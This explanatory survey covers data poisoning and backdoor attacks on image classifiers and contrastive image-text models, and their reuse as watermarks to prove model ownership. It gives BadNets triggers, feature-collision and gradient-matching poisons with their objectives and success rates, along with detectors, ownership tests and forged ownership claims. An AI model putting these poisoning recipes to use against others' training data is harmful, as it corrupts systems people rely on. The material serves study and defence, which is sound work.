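# Data poisoning of image classifiers and the verification of model ownership

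## What are data poisoning and model ownership verification?

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a training set so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. Model ownership verification means showing that someone else's suspect model derives from one's own. The most common proof of ownership uses data poisoning. The owner adds unusual examples to the training set and later checks whether the suspect model reacts to them.

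According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers' first poisoning attacks targeted worm detectors in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues note in their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) that most of the work since then concerns image classifiers, programs that sort a picture into one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit".

### How a classifier learns

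A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each class. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

To set the parameters, a developer collects images, attaches a label to each, and picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's probabilities depart from the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for one image is

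loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the class on the label. If a picture of a stop sign gets 0.9 for "stop sign", the loss is about 0.11; if it gets 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Training then goes round a loop, which Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, write out formally. The program computes the loss on the training images, works out for every parameter which direction would lower it, moves each one a small step that way, and starts again until the loss stops falling.

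The training loop doesn't check whether labels are true. If somebody labels a stop sign "speed limit", a classifier that has otherwise trained well will have a high loss on that image, so the image changes the parameters more than any single image the classifier already gets right. A classifier with enough parameters may memorise it. Duddu and colleagues measure memorisation as the difference between the probability that the classifier gives an image its label after training with that image and the probability after training without it. Outliers and mislabelled images are the most likely to have a large difference, and planted images are often one or the other.

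Cinà and colleagues treat the classifier as two parts. A feature extractor turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, and a classification layer sorts images by those numbers. Each image is a point in a space of features, which the classification layer divides into regions, one for each class. The border between two regions is a decision boundary. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features, and a poisoner can exploit this. Many developers save effort by taking a ready-made extractor and fitting only a new classification layer to their own smaller set of images, a form of fine-tuning. Poisoned images in that set can move the boundaries but do not change the features.

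### What poisoners want and what they control

Poisoning happens during training, while evasion happens afterwards. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an image, often imperceptibly, until the classifier mislabels it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. This makes evasion harder, but NIST notes that it takes more computing and that the classifier usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

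Poisoning attacks differ in how many images the attacker wants misclassified. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with a street-sign classifier and the boundary between stop signs and speed-limit signs. An attacker who wants general damage adds images that shift the whole boundary, so that ordinary stop signs fall on the wrong side. The victim will probably notice, because clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) drops. An attacker who wants one particular photograph misclassified only needs to move the boundary near that photograph, far enough to put it on the wrong side. Other attacks target a whole class or a recognisable part of one, which NIST calls subpopulation poisoning. The larger the group, the more poisoned examples these attacks need.

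In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the poisoner adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to some training images and labels them as a target class. The classifier learns to link the patch with that class, so the attacker can later add the patch to almost any image and get the chosen answer. The attacker must therefore be able to alter both the training set and the images at test time. Researchers report clean accuracy alongside the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted images that get the attacker's chosen answer. A good backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, so the usual check before release will miss it.

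Poisoners also differ in what they can access. Some control both images and labels, so they can mislabel images. Others control only the images, because human annotators or an automatic system assign the labels later. They must use clean-label poisoning, in which every altered image still has a label that looks right to a person. The attacker makes small changes to the pixels that cause large changes in the features. NIST considers this the more realistic case for backdoors, but says it typically requires more poisoned examples. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, so 50 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 is a rate of 0.1%.

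Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that developers collect data from anonymous sources on the web, so an outsider can get altered pictures into a training set without breaking into any system, by posting them online and waiting for a crawler to collect them. They also cite a survey in which companies feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. Fewer real incidents are on record than that fear would suggest. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all systems that kept learning from what users sent them. For images, Cinà and colleagues mention extremists who tagged pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. That was crude mislabelling of search results, and most knowledge of subtler attacks, such as planting a hidden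 trigger in a classifier, comes from laboratories.

Differential privacy is a general protection against poisoning that also bears on model ownership. It mathematically limits how much any single training example can change the outcome of training, and developers usually achieve it by adding noise to the parameter updates. Its inventors meant it to protect people's records, but Goldblum and colleagues observe that it also limits the effect of a small number of poisoned examples.

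### Copied models and imitated models

Trained models are easy to copy, even though they are expensive to produce. Dark Reading's *Companies Borrow Attack Technique to Watermark Machine Learning Models* put the cost of training sophisticated models at tens of thousands to millions of dollars, and those figures predate today's largest systems.

Sometimes a rival takes the model itself. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) describes such a case, though the model turns selfies into cartoon characters and is not a classifier. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, trained it on drawings by its own artists, and Yiruike then launched a similar effect in its app B612. On March 31, 2025, the court, hearing an appeal, found the two models nearly identical in their architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, the parts that process the image. Yiruike offered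 no evidence of substantial differences and lost under unfair-competition law, though the judges refused to treat the model as a copyrighted work. Proof was fairly easy because the court could compare the internals of both models.

Imitation leaves much less to compare. The attacker sends images to a model that its owner offers as an online service, writes down the answers, and trains a substitute on the resulting pairs. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, collected 47 papers that do this to image classifiers. The service may return only a label or the full list of probabilities, and probabilities make for better substitutes. Researchers judge the result in two ways. Write f for the original, g for the substitute, and y for the true label of a test image x:

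- accuracy is the share of test images for which g(x) = y;
- fidelity is the share for which g(x) = f(x).

The difference matters for ownership because shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than similar accuracy. Two independently trained models can both reach 90% accuracy and still fail on different images, whereas a substitute with perfect fidelity repeats every one of the original's mistakes.

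Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 50,000 queries, often at most one per image in the original training set. Attacks that use no real pictures usually need millions. But the targets were mostly small. Of the 47 papers, 38 used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and none tried the more advanced architectures, such as vision transformers, that performed best on it. It is therefore less clear how many queries it would take to imitate a large modern classifier.

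Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it also has legitimate uses: companies routinely do it with their own models. The largest alleged abuses concern language models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories drew more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI later accused six Chinese companies of doing the same. A substitute made this way can have a different architecture and different parameters, so the comparison that settled the Beijing case might not reveal the copying, and the owner has to look for evidence in how the model behaves.

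### The parties and the test

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dispute with three parties: an accuser who says that a model is stolen, a suspect who holds it, and a judge, who may be a court or another trusted body. Data poisoning adds a fourth party, the data supplier, who may be honest, may be a poisoner, or may have their own claim against anyone who trains on the data without permission.

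The accuser's evidence is usually a set of images and the outputs that a copy of the model should produce for them. If the owner trained the model to produce those outputs, they form a model watermark, and the secret images and labels are its trigger set. If the owner instead found a trait the model already had, that trait is a fingerprint. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the accuser must first file a timestamped commitment, a cryptographic seal on the model and the images, so that nobody can invent evidence after seeing the suspect model. The judge then checks the seal and its date and runs both models on the images.

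Such a test requires only black-box access, meaning the ability to send images and read answers, and it can be run without the suspect's knowledge. White-box access means having the model's files. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes two ways an examiner might get them: from a copy redistributed publicly without permission, or through legal access for a forensic examination. An owner who only suspects a rival's online service has neither option, at least at first.

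Suppose, then, that a black-box test shows some agreement. The judge must decide whether luck could explain it, and a hypothesis test is the standard tool. Say the classifier has ten classes and the owner planted ten odd images, each with a label drawn at random. The suspect model gives the owner's label on five of them. The test starts from the innocent explanation, which statisticians call the null hypothesis: the suspect model is independent, meaning that it has nothing to do with the accuser's model or data, and it hits each label with a chance of one in ten. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this striking if the null hypothesis holds. Treating the ten images as separate draws, one adds up the chances of five, six and so on up to ten matches:

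p = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), for k = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.0016.

About one in 600 independent models would get at least five matches by chance. Three matches would give p ≈ 0.07, which is weak evidence for an accusation.

People often mistake that number for the probability that the suspect is innocent. An owner who tests 600 unrelated models should expect about one of them to match this well. The number also depends on the assumption that an independent model gives the owner's answer one time in ten. If the planted images happen to resemble the classes on their labels, independent models might give that answer half the time, and the same five matches would then have a p-value of 0.62 and prove nothing. The choice of images therefore matters as much as the number of matches, and the accuser makes that choice. The judge can guard against a misleading choice by training some independent models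 and seeing how they answer, which is one of several ways to set the threshold that Liu and colleagues discuss.

Dataset owners use the same reasoning. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset watermark, a detectable trace that a dataset leaves in any model trained on it. The watermark's designers plant it by poisoning the dataset and verify it with a hypothesis test on the suspect model.

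### One technique with two uses

A training set of 50,000 images might include 50 photographs of stop signs that have a yellow square in one corner and are labelled "speed limit". These photographs are an attack if an outsider added them, hoping to put yellow stickers on real signs later, and a watermark if the model's owner added them and kept them secret, hoping to recognise a stolen copy. The training loop runs the same way in both cases, and so does any program that searches the trained model for a backdoor.

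Dark Reading traces the method to BadNets, a 2017 paper in which researchers at New York University planted backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs as a warning. Others soon used the idea to mark models. Beat Buesser, a security researcher at IBM, told the magazine that the attack and the marking are "two sides of the same technique", and that the difference depends mainly on the user's goals.

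Data poisoned with good intentions can still harm authorised users who train on it without knowing that it is poisoned. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) address this risk in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*. In their example, a company publishes dashcam footage that has been altered so that models trained on it perform badly. They propose that the company add a second hidden signal to the images. An approved laboratory receives a secret key, which is a list of numbers. It multiplies the pixel values by the key, adds up the products, and treats a high total as a sign of poisoning. It can then use the company's software to remove the alteration. The scheme relies on whoever planted the images to declare it, which seems right, since the purpose of a planted image can't be determined from its pixels.

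Data poisoning and ownership verification can interfere with each other when they use the same method. A company may train a classifier on images from the web, add its own trigger set as a watermark, and never learn that the web images included a stranger's poisoned examples. The same parameters have to encode both the watermark and the poison, and an owner who tested the watermark only on clean data does not know how well it will work on a poisoned model.

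Defences against poisoning may also erase the proof of ownership. Some defences remove outliers from the training set, and the images in a trigger set are often outliers by design. Differential privacy limits the influence of any small group of images, including the owner's. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that memorisation and overfitting (doing well on the training images but worse on new ones) underlie many such side effects, because one defence may suppress what another relies on. They give the example of adversarial training, which protects against evasion but makes it easier to find out whether a particular image was in the training set.

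An accuser can also fake proof of ownership. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes for settling ownership and attacked several well-known ones by choosing test images that unrelated models tend to get wrong in the same way. In realistic settings, their false claims, which pass the test even though the suspect model is independent, succeeded against every scheme they tried. One of the models they falsely claimed was the one behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

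## How can planted training images change what a classifier does?

A poisoner can influence a classifier's parameters only by choosing some of its training images before the developer trains it. They therefore have to start with the output they want and work out which images would train the classifier to give it.

### Two nested optimisations

Say the poisoner wants one particular photograph, z, to come out as the target class, t. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write the problem as one optimisation inside another. In slightly simplified notation, the poisoner must

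choose Δ to minimise L(F(z, θ′), t),

where θ′ is the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ), for i = 1 to N.

- F(x, θ) is the classifier's output for an image x when its parameters are θ, and L is the loss.
- xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th of the N training images and its label.
- Δᵢ is the change that the poisoner makes to the pixels of image i. It is zero for every image outside the poisoner's control. For the others, no pixel may change by more than a bound ε, typically 8 to 32 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.
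- θ′ is the set of parameters that training arrives at. It depends on Δ, and the poisoner has no other way to influence it.

The developer solves the inner problem through ordinary training, without knowing about the outer one. Cinà and colleagues add a second term to the outer problem, the loss on ordinary images with their true labels, so that the poisoner also tries to preserve accuracy on clean images. In a backdoor attack, the outer loss covers many images with the trigger instead of the single photograph z, and the poisoner may also be able to change the labels yᵢ.

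Early researchers could solve the inner problem exactly for simple models such as support vector machines, but this isn't possible for deep networks. To learn how one pixel of one poisoned image affects the answer on z, the poisoner would have to trace its influence through every step of training. Geiping and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 40 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128, or about 15,600 steps. The developer also starts from random parameters, shuffles the images, and randomly crops and flips them, so the poisoner doesn't know which sequence of steps to trace.

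Researchers have tried simulating only a few steps of training. Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2017 method that simulated several steps but was applied only to a single-layer network. MetaPoison (2020) simulated two steps ahead on 24 networks at different stages of training. It worked on CIFAR-10, but by Geiping and colleagues' count it took as much computation as 8,893 passes of ordinary training. They estimated that it would take one graphics processor over 500 days on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

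The problem is hard because the poisoner's options are limited. Someone who could add z itself to the training set with the label t would hardly need to optimise anything, because the network would memorise it. Practical attacks either assume some control over labels or replace the nested problem with one that takes less computation.

### A trigger and a changed label

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) assumed that the attacker fully controls the labels. They copied randomly chosen training images, pasted a trigger onto the copies, relabelled them and trained on the enlarged set.

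The first test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. A separate network was trained for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. Error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the planted images, and in some cases it was slightly lower. On digits with the bright pixel, the networks gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time. In another version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up, which worked on more than 99% of images. The attack still succeeded when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, or roughly 6,000 images.

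The second test used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto images of stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The three resulting networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with these triggers as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

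Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 90.0% for the clean network and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three poisoned ones. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell much more than the average in the network with the bomb trigger, from 88.3% to 76.3%. A developer with a clean network to compare might have noticed that drop, but a victim of this attack has usually outsourced the training and has no such network.

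In the traffic-sign networks, the researchers found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only when the trigger was present. These neurons also let the backdoor survive when the network was reused. When a simulated victim kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs, the new classifier was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A classifier built the same way from a network without the backdoor was 72.7% and 70.2% accurate on the same two sets.

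Gu and colleagues let their attacker run the whole training process, and they sometimes had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work. Later work dropped that assumption. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, reran the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who could only alter data. They poisoned 250 of the 50,000 training images (0.5%), and the victim trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. The attack success rate was 100%. The poisoner needs control over the labels but no knowledge of the network, since a fixed patch doesn't depend on anyone's parameters. For the same reason, the attack works even when the victim trains the network from scratch.

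A poisoner who can't control the labels has to put the trigger on images that already belong to the target class. This is harder because the trigger then competes with the real features of the class, as *Checkerboard* (2026) points out. A network that can recognise a speed-limit sign by its digits gains little from also learning a sticker used as the trigger. Most of the stronger clean-label backdoors therefore involve training a stand-in model and using it to strengthen the trigger. The trigger in *Checkerboard* is a pixel pattern computed from a formula and needs neither a stand-in model nor repeated optimisation.

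### A hidden class under a known label

A trigger isn't always necessary. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) add training images of something the classifier has no class for, labeled as one of its existing classes. The classifier learns to treat the new thing as a variety of that class. They suggest that an attacker could use this to get past an access-control system or to make a classifier label a foe as a friend.

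The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 by relabelling all the training images of one class (the hidden class) as one of the other nine (the target class). This changed the labels of 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, a poisoning rate of 10%. The test was repeated for all 90 combinations of hidden and target class. On average, the poisoned networks classified 93.4% of new images from the hidden class as the target class. An unpoisoned network trained on only the other nine classes would also put some of these images in the target class, because it must assign every image to one of the nine. Averaged over all the target classes, that share would be one in nine, or 11%. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the attack success rate was 77.2%.

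The poisoned networks had a clean accuracy of 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on TinyImageNet, compared with 93.5% and 74.0% for unpoisoned networks. The test sets contain only the known classes, so these figures don't measure how the networks classify images from the hidden class.

The attack changes a classifier's answer for one whole class of images, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the network or access to test images. Yang and colleagues' networks learned the changed answer in ordinary training. But anyone who looks through the training images can see trucks labelled as frogs. The experiments also relabelled every available image of the hidden class, so they don't show whether relabelling a small number would work.

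Yang and colleagues propose a detector for someone who has the finished model but not its training data. It needs access to the model's internals and 30 clean images of each known class.

1. For each known class, find the features that the network relies on. The detector learns a mask over the features such that the network still recognises the class from the features inside the mask but not from those outside it.
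2. Average the masked features of the 30 images to get one typical direction for the class.
3. Start from a random image u and adjust it to minimise C(u) + wH(u). C(u) is the average similarity between the features of u and the typical directions, counting only positive similarities. H(u) is the entropy of the network's probabilities, which is low when the network is confident, and w is a small weight.
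4. Repeat from 64 random starts. Among the images that get a confident answer, take the one with the lowest C(u). If that value is below a threshold, flag the model and name the confident answer as the target class.

The reasoning is that an honest network shouldn't be confident about an image that resembles none of its classes, whereas a poisoned network has learned a whole category of such images. The researchers scored the detector by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 means perfect separation of poisoned from honest models and 0.5 normally means guessing. It scored 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.60 and 0.36 for Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector that looks for triggers. The researchers counted a detection only if it also named the right target class, which is probably how a score can fall below 0.5. They calculated each score from 90 poisoned models and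 only 10 honest ones, so the rate of false alarms is quite uncertain. The images the search produces can also hint at what was hidden. When the hidden class was aeroplanes, many contained cross shapes like a fuselage and wings.

### Colliding features

Both of these attacks leave mislabelled images in the training set. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted to change the answer on a single photograph using only images whose labels look right. Their method starts from an ordinary image b of the target class, say a frog, and looks for the image x that minimises

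‖f(x) − f(z)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f(x) is the list of features of x. The first term is small when x and the chosen photograph z have nearly the same features. The second is small when x looks like b, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The computer alternates between changing x slightly to bring its features closer to those of z and moving its pixels slightly back towards b. The result still looks like a frog to a person, who labels it "frog", but the network computes features for it that are close to those of z.

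The effect depends on which parts of the network the developer trains. If the feature extractor is fixed and only the classification layer is new, training has to move the decision boundary until the poisoned frog is on the frog side. Since z has almost the same features, it usually ends up on the frog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this with InceptionV3, a pretrained network, and a new classification layer that told dogs from fish. The training set had 900 images of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, once for each test image, adding a single poisoned image each time (0.06% of the training set). The attack always worked, and the classifier's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on the test set, which was 99.5% without poisoning, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst. The decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees. The researchers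 explain that the attack could succeed every time because the new layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit all of the images, including the poisoned one.

When the developer trains every layer, one poisoned image isn't enough. In a trial with an aeroplane as z and a poisoned frog, the decision boundary barely moved. Instead, training changed the early layers, correcting the flaw that the attack exploited by moving the poisoned frog's features back among those of other frogs. The aeroplane's features stayed where they were.

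The researchers' answer was to blend a faint copy of z into each frog before running the optimisation:

b ← 0.3z + 0.7b.

At this 30% opacity, the poisoned image and z share real visual content, which the network can't easily learn to separate. (The paper calls the blending "watermarking", but it is unrelated to model watermarks.) The attack also used many different base images, so that no single correction to the early layers would work for all of them. In these runs the boundary still hardly shifted, but z moved in feature space until it lay among the images of the target class.

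The researchers tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an older network. With 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of the training set, about 60% of attempts to make the network classify a bird as a dog succeeded. That estimate comes from only 30 trials and could easily be off by ten points. Attempts to make it classify an aeroplane as a frog succeeded 53% of the time on randomly chosen aeroplanes, and 70% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. In a further test on one aeroplane, the attack failed when the researchers left out any one of the blending, the optimisation or the variety of base images. The blended aeroplane is often hard to spot in a 32-by-32-pixel picture, though it becomes noticeable at 50% opacity.

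Shafahi and colleagues started these experiments with parameters they had already trained on clean data, which the poisoner also knew, and retrained the network for only ten passes. The results show that feature collision can survive retraining of all layers, but they provide little evidence about training from scratch, where the features that the poisoner targeted don't exist yet. Later attacks depended less on one known extractor. Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope surround z with several poisoned images in the feature spaces of a group of networks at once. Bullseye Polytope also places z at the centre of those images, which makes the attack more reliable.

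### Matching gradients

Geiping and colleagues set out to poison classifiers that are trained from scratch. They began with an easy attack that the poisoner isn't allowed to use, adding z to the training set under the label t. The mislabelled z would affect training through its gradient, which lists how the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so correctly labelled images that produced a gradient in the same direction should have much the same effect.

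Let a be the gradient for z with the label t, and let g be the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images with their correct labels. The poisoner minimises

B = 1 − (a · g) / (‖a‖ ‖g‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The formula ignores the lengths of the gradients because they vary too much during training for the poisoner to match them throughout.

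The attack starts with a network already trained on clean data and picks some images from the target class. It adds small random changes to the images, then adjusts those changes over 250 steps to lower B, without changing any pixel by more than ε. At each step, it randomly shifts and flips the images, as the victim is likely to do. It repeats the process from eight random starts and keeps the set of changes with the lowest B. Every layer contributes to the gradient, whereas feature collision uses only the output of the last feature layer.

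The mathematical argument for why this works is short. If one training step of size α follows a gradient h, the loss on z with the label t changes by approximately

−α ‖a‖ ‖h‖ cos γ,

where γ is the angle between a and h. As long as the angle stays below 90 degrees and the steps are small enough, every step that the developer takes also helps the poisoner. The weak point is that the poisoner aligns the gradients for one finished network, while the victim's network passes through thousands of other states. Geiping and colleagues have no proof that the alignment carries over, but they measured it. In a poisoned ResNet-18 the average cosine stayed positive throughout training, while in a clean one it turned negative after the early phase.

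They then compared methods on CIFAR-10, training networks from random parameters with 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set. They trained eight new networks for each of ten random pairs of photograph and target class. For feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, they used the published objectives in their own procedure. They limited pixel changes to 32 for the small network and 16 for ResNet-18, except that MetaPoison used 16 for both because it performed better that way.

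| Method | Success on a six-layer network | Success on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

Feature collision can work on a shallow network trained from scratch, but it almost never works on a deeper one. Which attack works best also varies by dataset. Goldblum and colleagues cite a benchmark in which gradient matching did best on CIFAR-10 but Bullseye Polytope beat it on TinyImageNet.

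Gradient matching is also fast enough for large datasets, taking less than four hours on one graphics processor for ImageNet. Changing 0.05% of the training images, about 640, by at most 8 per pixel fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 in 80% of cases.

The attacker doesn't need the full training set or the victim's starting parameters, but knowing the architecture and training routine helps a great deal. When the victim randomly cropped and flipped images and the attacker hadn't prepared for it, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 32.5%. Simulating the cropping and flipping brought it back up to 91%. In a harder test with smaller pixel changes, poisoned images made for ResNet-18 worked on 45% of ResNet-18 networks but only 8% of VGG11 networks, which have a quite different design. Preparing the images on a mixture of architectures raised the VGG11 figure to 35%. On Google's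 Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose architecture the researchers didn't know, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer in one run out of five, even with changes of up to 32 per pixel.

The attack targets one image at a time and gets weaker when spread over more. With 500 poisoned images, it fooled a network 90% of the time when aimed at one photograph, but succeeded on only 36% of photographs when aimed at four.

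These methods are old for this field, but *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, still uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its representative clean-label attacks. Recent work has mostly refined estimates of how well they work. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues ran gradient matching on 100 aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, with each of the nine other classes as the target. Each of the 900 attacks used 500 poisoned images and was tested on eight newly trained networks. The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks were close to that average. Of the 900, 59% worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

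Much of the difference depends on the photograph. Xu and colleagues trained clean networks many times and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly during training. Poisoning succeeded about 94% of the time for images that the networks often got wrong. For images that they nearly always got right, the rate fell as low as 47% for some target classes. This agrees with Shafahi and colleagues' result on low-confidence aeroplanes. A poisoner who can choose among several photographs will therefore do much better than the average suggests, while one who needs a particular, easily recognised object may fail.

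### Why clean accuracy gives no warning

An attack on a single photograph can leave test accuracy almost unchanged. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so one wrong answer lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and the chosen photograph need not be in the test set at all. In one comparison, Geiping and colleagues measured 92.25% accuracy for clean networks and 92.12% for poisoned ones. The clean figure alone had a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, so a developer couldn't tell that gap from random variation between training runs.

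A backdoor affects far more images, but none of them are in an ordinary test set. Wang and colleagues work out how much it should change the answers on the images that are. Let ρ be the poisoning rate, p(x) the density of ordinary images around x, and q(x) the density of triggered images there. Let m(x) be the probability that a clean classifier gives to the target class. If the victim's network learns the poisoned data perfectly, their formulas imply that poisoning raises that probability by

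(1 − m(x)) × ρq(x) / [(1 − ρ)p(x) + ρq(x)].

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the fraction of training images that are poisoned is about 0.0001 in a region where ordinary images are 100 times as dense as triggered ones, so the network's answer for an ordinary photograph there stays the same. In a region where triggered images are 1,000 times as dense as ordinary ones, the fraction is 0.91, and the network will almost certainly choose the target class for a triggered image. If triggered images were spread exactly like ordinary ones, the fraction would be 0.01 everywhere and the attack would fail. A backdoor works because the trigger moves images to a region with little ordinary data, where clean accuracy doesn't measure performance.

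Wang and colleagues turned this observation into an attack. A generator network produces a different faint pattern for each image, rather than a fixed patch, and changes no pixel by more than 4 out of 255. A second network estimates the ratio of p to q, and the poisoner trains the two networks in turn so that the triggered images move into sparse regions. The poisoner labels these images as the target class and, as in BadNets, must add the trigger again at test time. The poisoner needs no access to the victim's training but must train their own clean classifier to design the trigger.

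Without a defence, the new attack is no more effective than BadNets, the 2017 attack. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, both succeeded 100% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 90.6% for the new attack and 92.0% for BadNets. The new attack does better when the victim retrains the finished network on a small set of clean images, a common way to remove backdoors. After the strongest version of this defence that Wang and colleagues tried, the new attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 0% for BadNets. The backdoor presumably survives because it lies in regions with hardly any clean images, so retraining does little to correct it.

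The advantage depends on the poisoner's resources. The attack's success rate after a related form of retraining fell from 79% to 13% when Wang and colleagues designed the trigger with a much smaller clean classifier. Cleaning the images before training also worked much better than retraining afterwards. A method called SampDetox reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 17% for the new attack and 2% for BadNets.

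## How few poisoned images are enough?

Researchers have made attacks work with a single poisoned image in a small training set, and with one poisoned image per million in a very large set. Other attacks took thousands of images. The attacker's goal explains some of that range, and how the victim trains the classifier explains much of the rest.

### Measured budgets

The lowest poisoning rates come from contrastive learning, in which a developer trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar features. The pair can then classify a picture by picking the class whose description ("a photo of a dog") has the closest features. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained such models on 3 million captioned web images, using the design of OpenAI's CLIP. To get one photograph misclassified, they added the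 photograph itself to the training set with captions that fitted the target class, which a clean-label attack can't do. With three such additions, the models picked the target class out of 1,000 options 40% of the time. For a backdoor, they put a small patch on 300 different images and gave them captions from the target class, and this attack succeeded 50% of the time.

Poisoners who can't choose the labels used to need hundreds of images when the victim trained from scratch. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) brought this down to tens in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*. They generated new pictures of the target class with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. At each step they nudged the picture towards a lower gradient-matching loss. They then ran ordinary gradient matching on the results and kept the images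 with the lowest loss. With 50 of these images in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 20% for gradient matching on ordinary photographs. Before the final pixel changes, human annotators gave the generated pictures the intended label 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for real CIFAR-10 images. The attack success rates are all multiples of 10%, so each probably rests on about ten trials.

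The table lists these results alongside those from the previous section. It also includes a test on about 400 million web images, from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues' *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), and one on much simpler classifiers, from Khan and Abusaqer's *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026).

| Attack | Poisoned images | Training set | Rate | Success | Source |
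|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, clean labels, only the last layer trained | 1 | 1,801 | 0.06% | 100% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| One photograph, clean labels, all layers retrained | 50 | 50,000 | 0.1% | about 60% | Shafahi and colleagues |
| One photograph, clean labels, from scratch | 500 | 50,000 | 1% | 90% | Geiping and colleagues |
| One photograph, clean labels, from scratch | about 640 | 1.3 million | 0.05% | 80% | Geiping and colleagues |
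| One photograph, generated images, from scratch | 25 | 50,000 | 0.05% | 30% | Souri and colleagues |
| One photograph, generated images, from scratch | 50 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 70% | Souri and colleagues |
| One photograph, generated images, from scratch | 50 | 1.3 million | 0.004% | 50% | Souri and colleagues |
| One photograph, chosen captions, contrastive | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% | Carlini and Terzis |
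| One photograph, chosen captions, contrastive | 15 | 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% | Carlini and Terzis |
| One photograph, existing captions, contrastive | 1,000 | about 400 million | 0.00025% | 60% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Backdoor, generated images, from scratch | 50 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 48% | Souri and colleagues |
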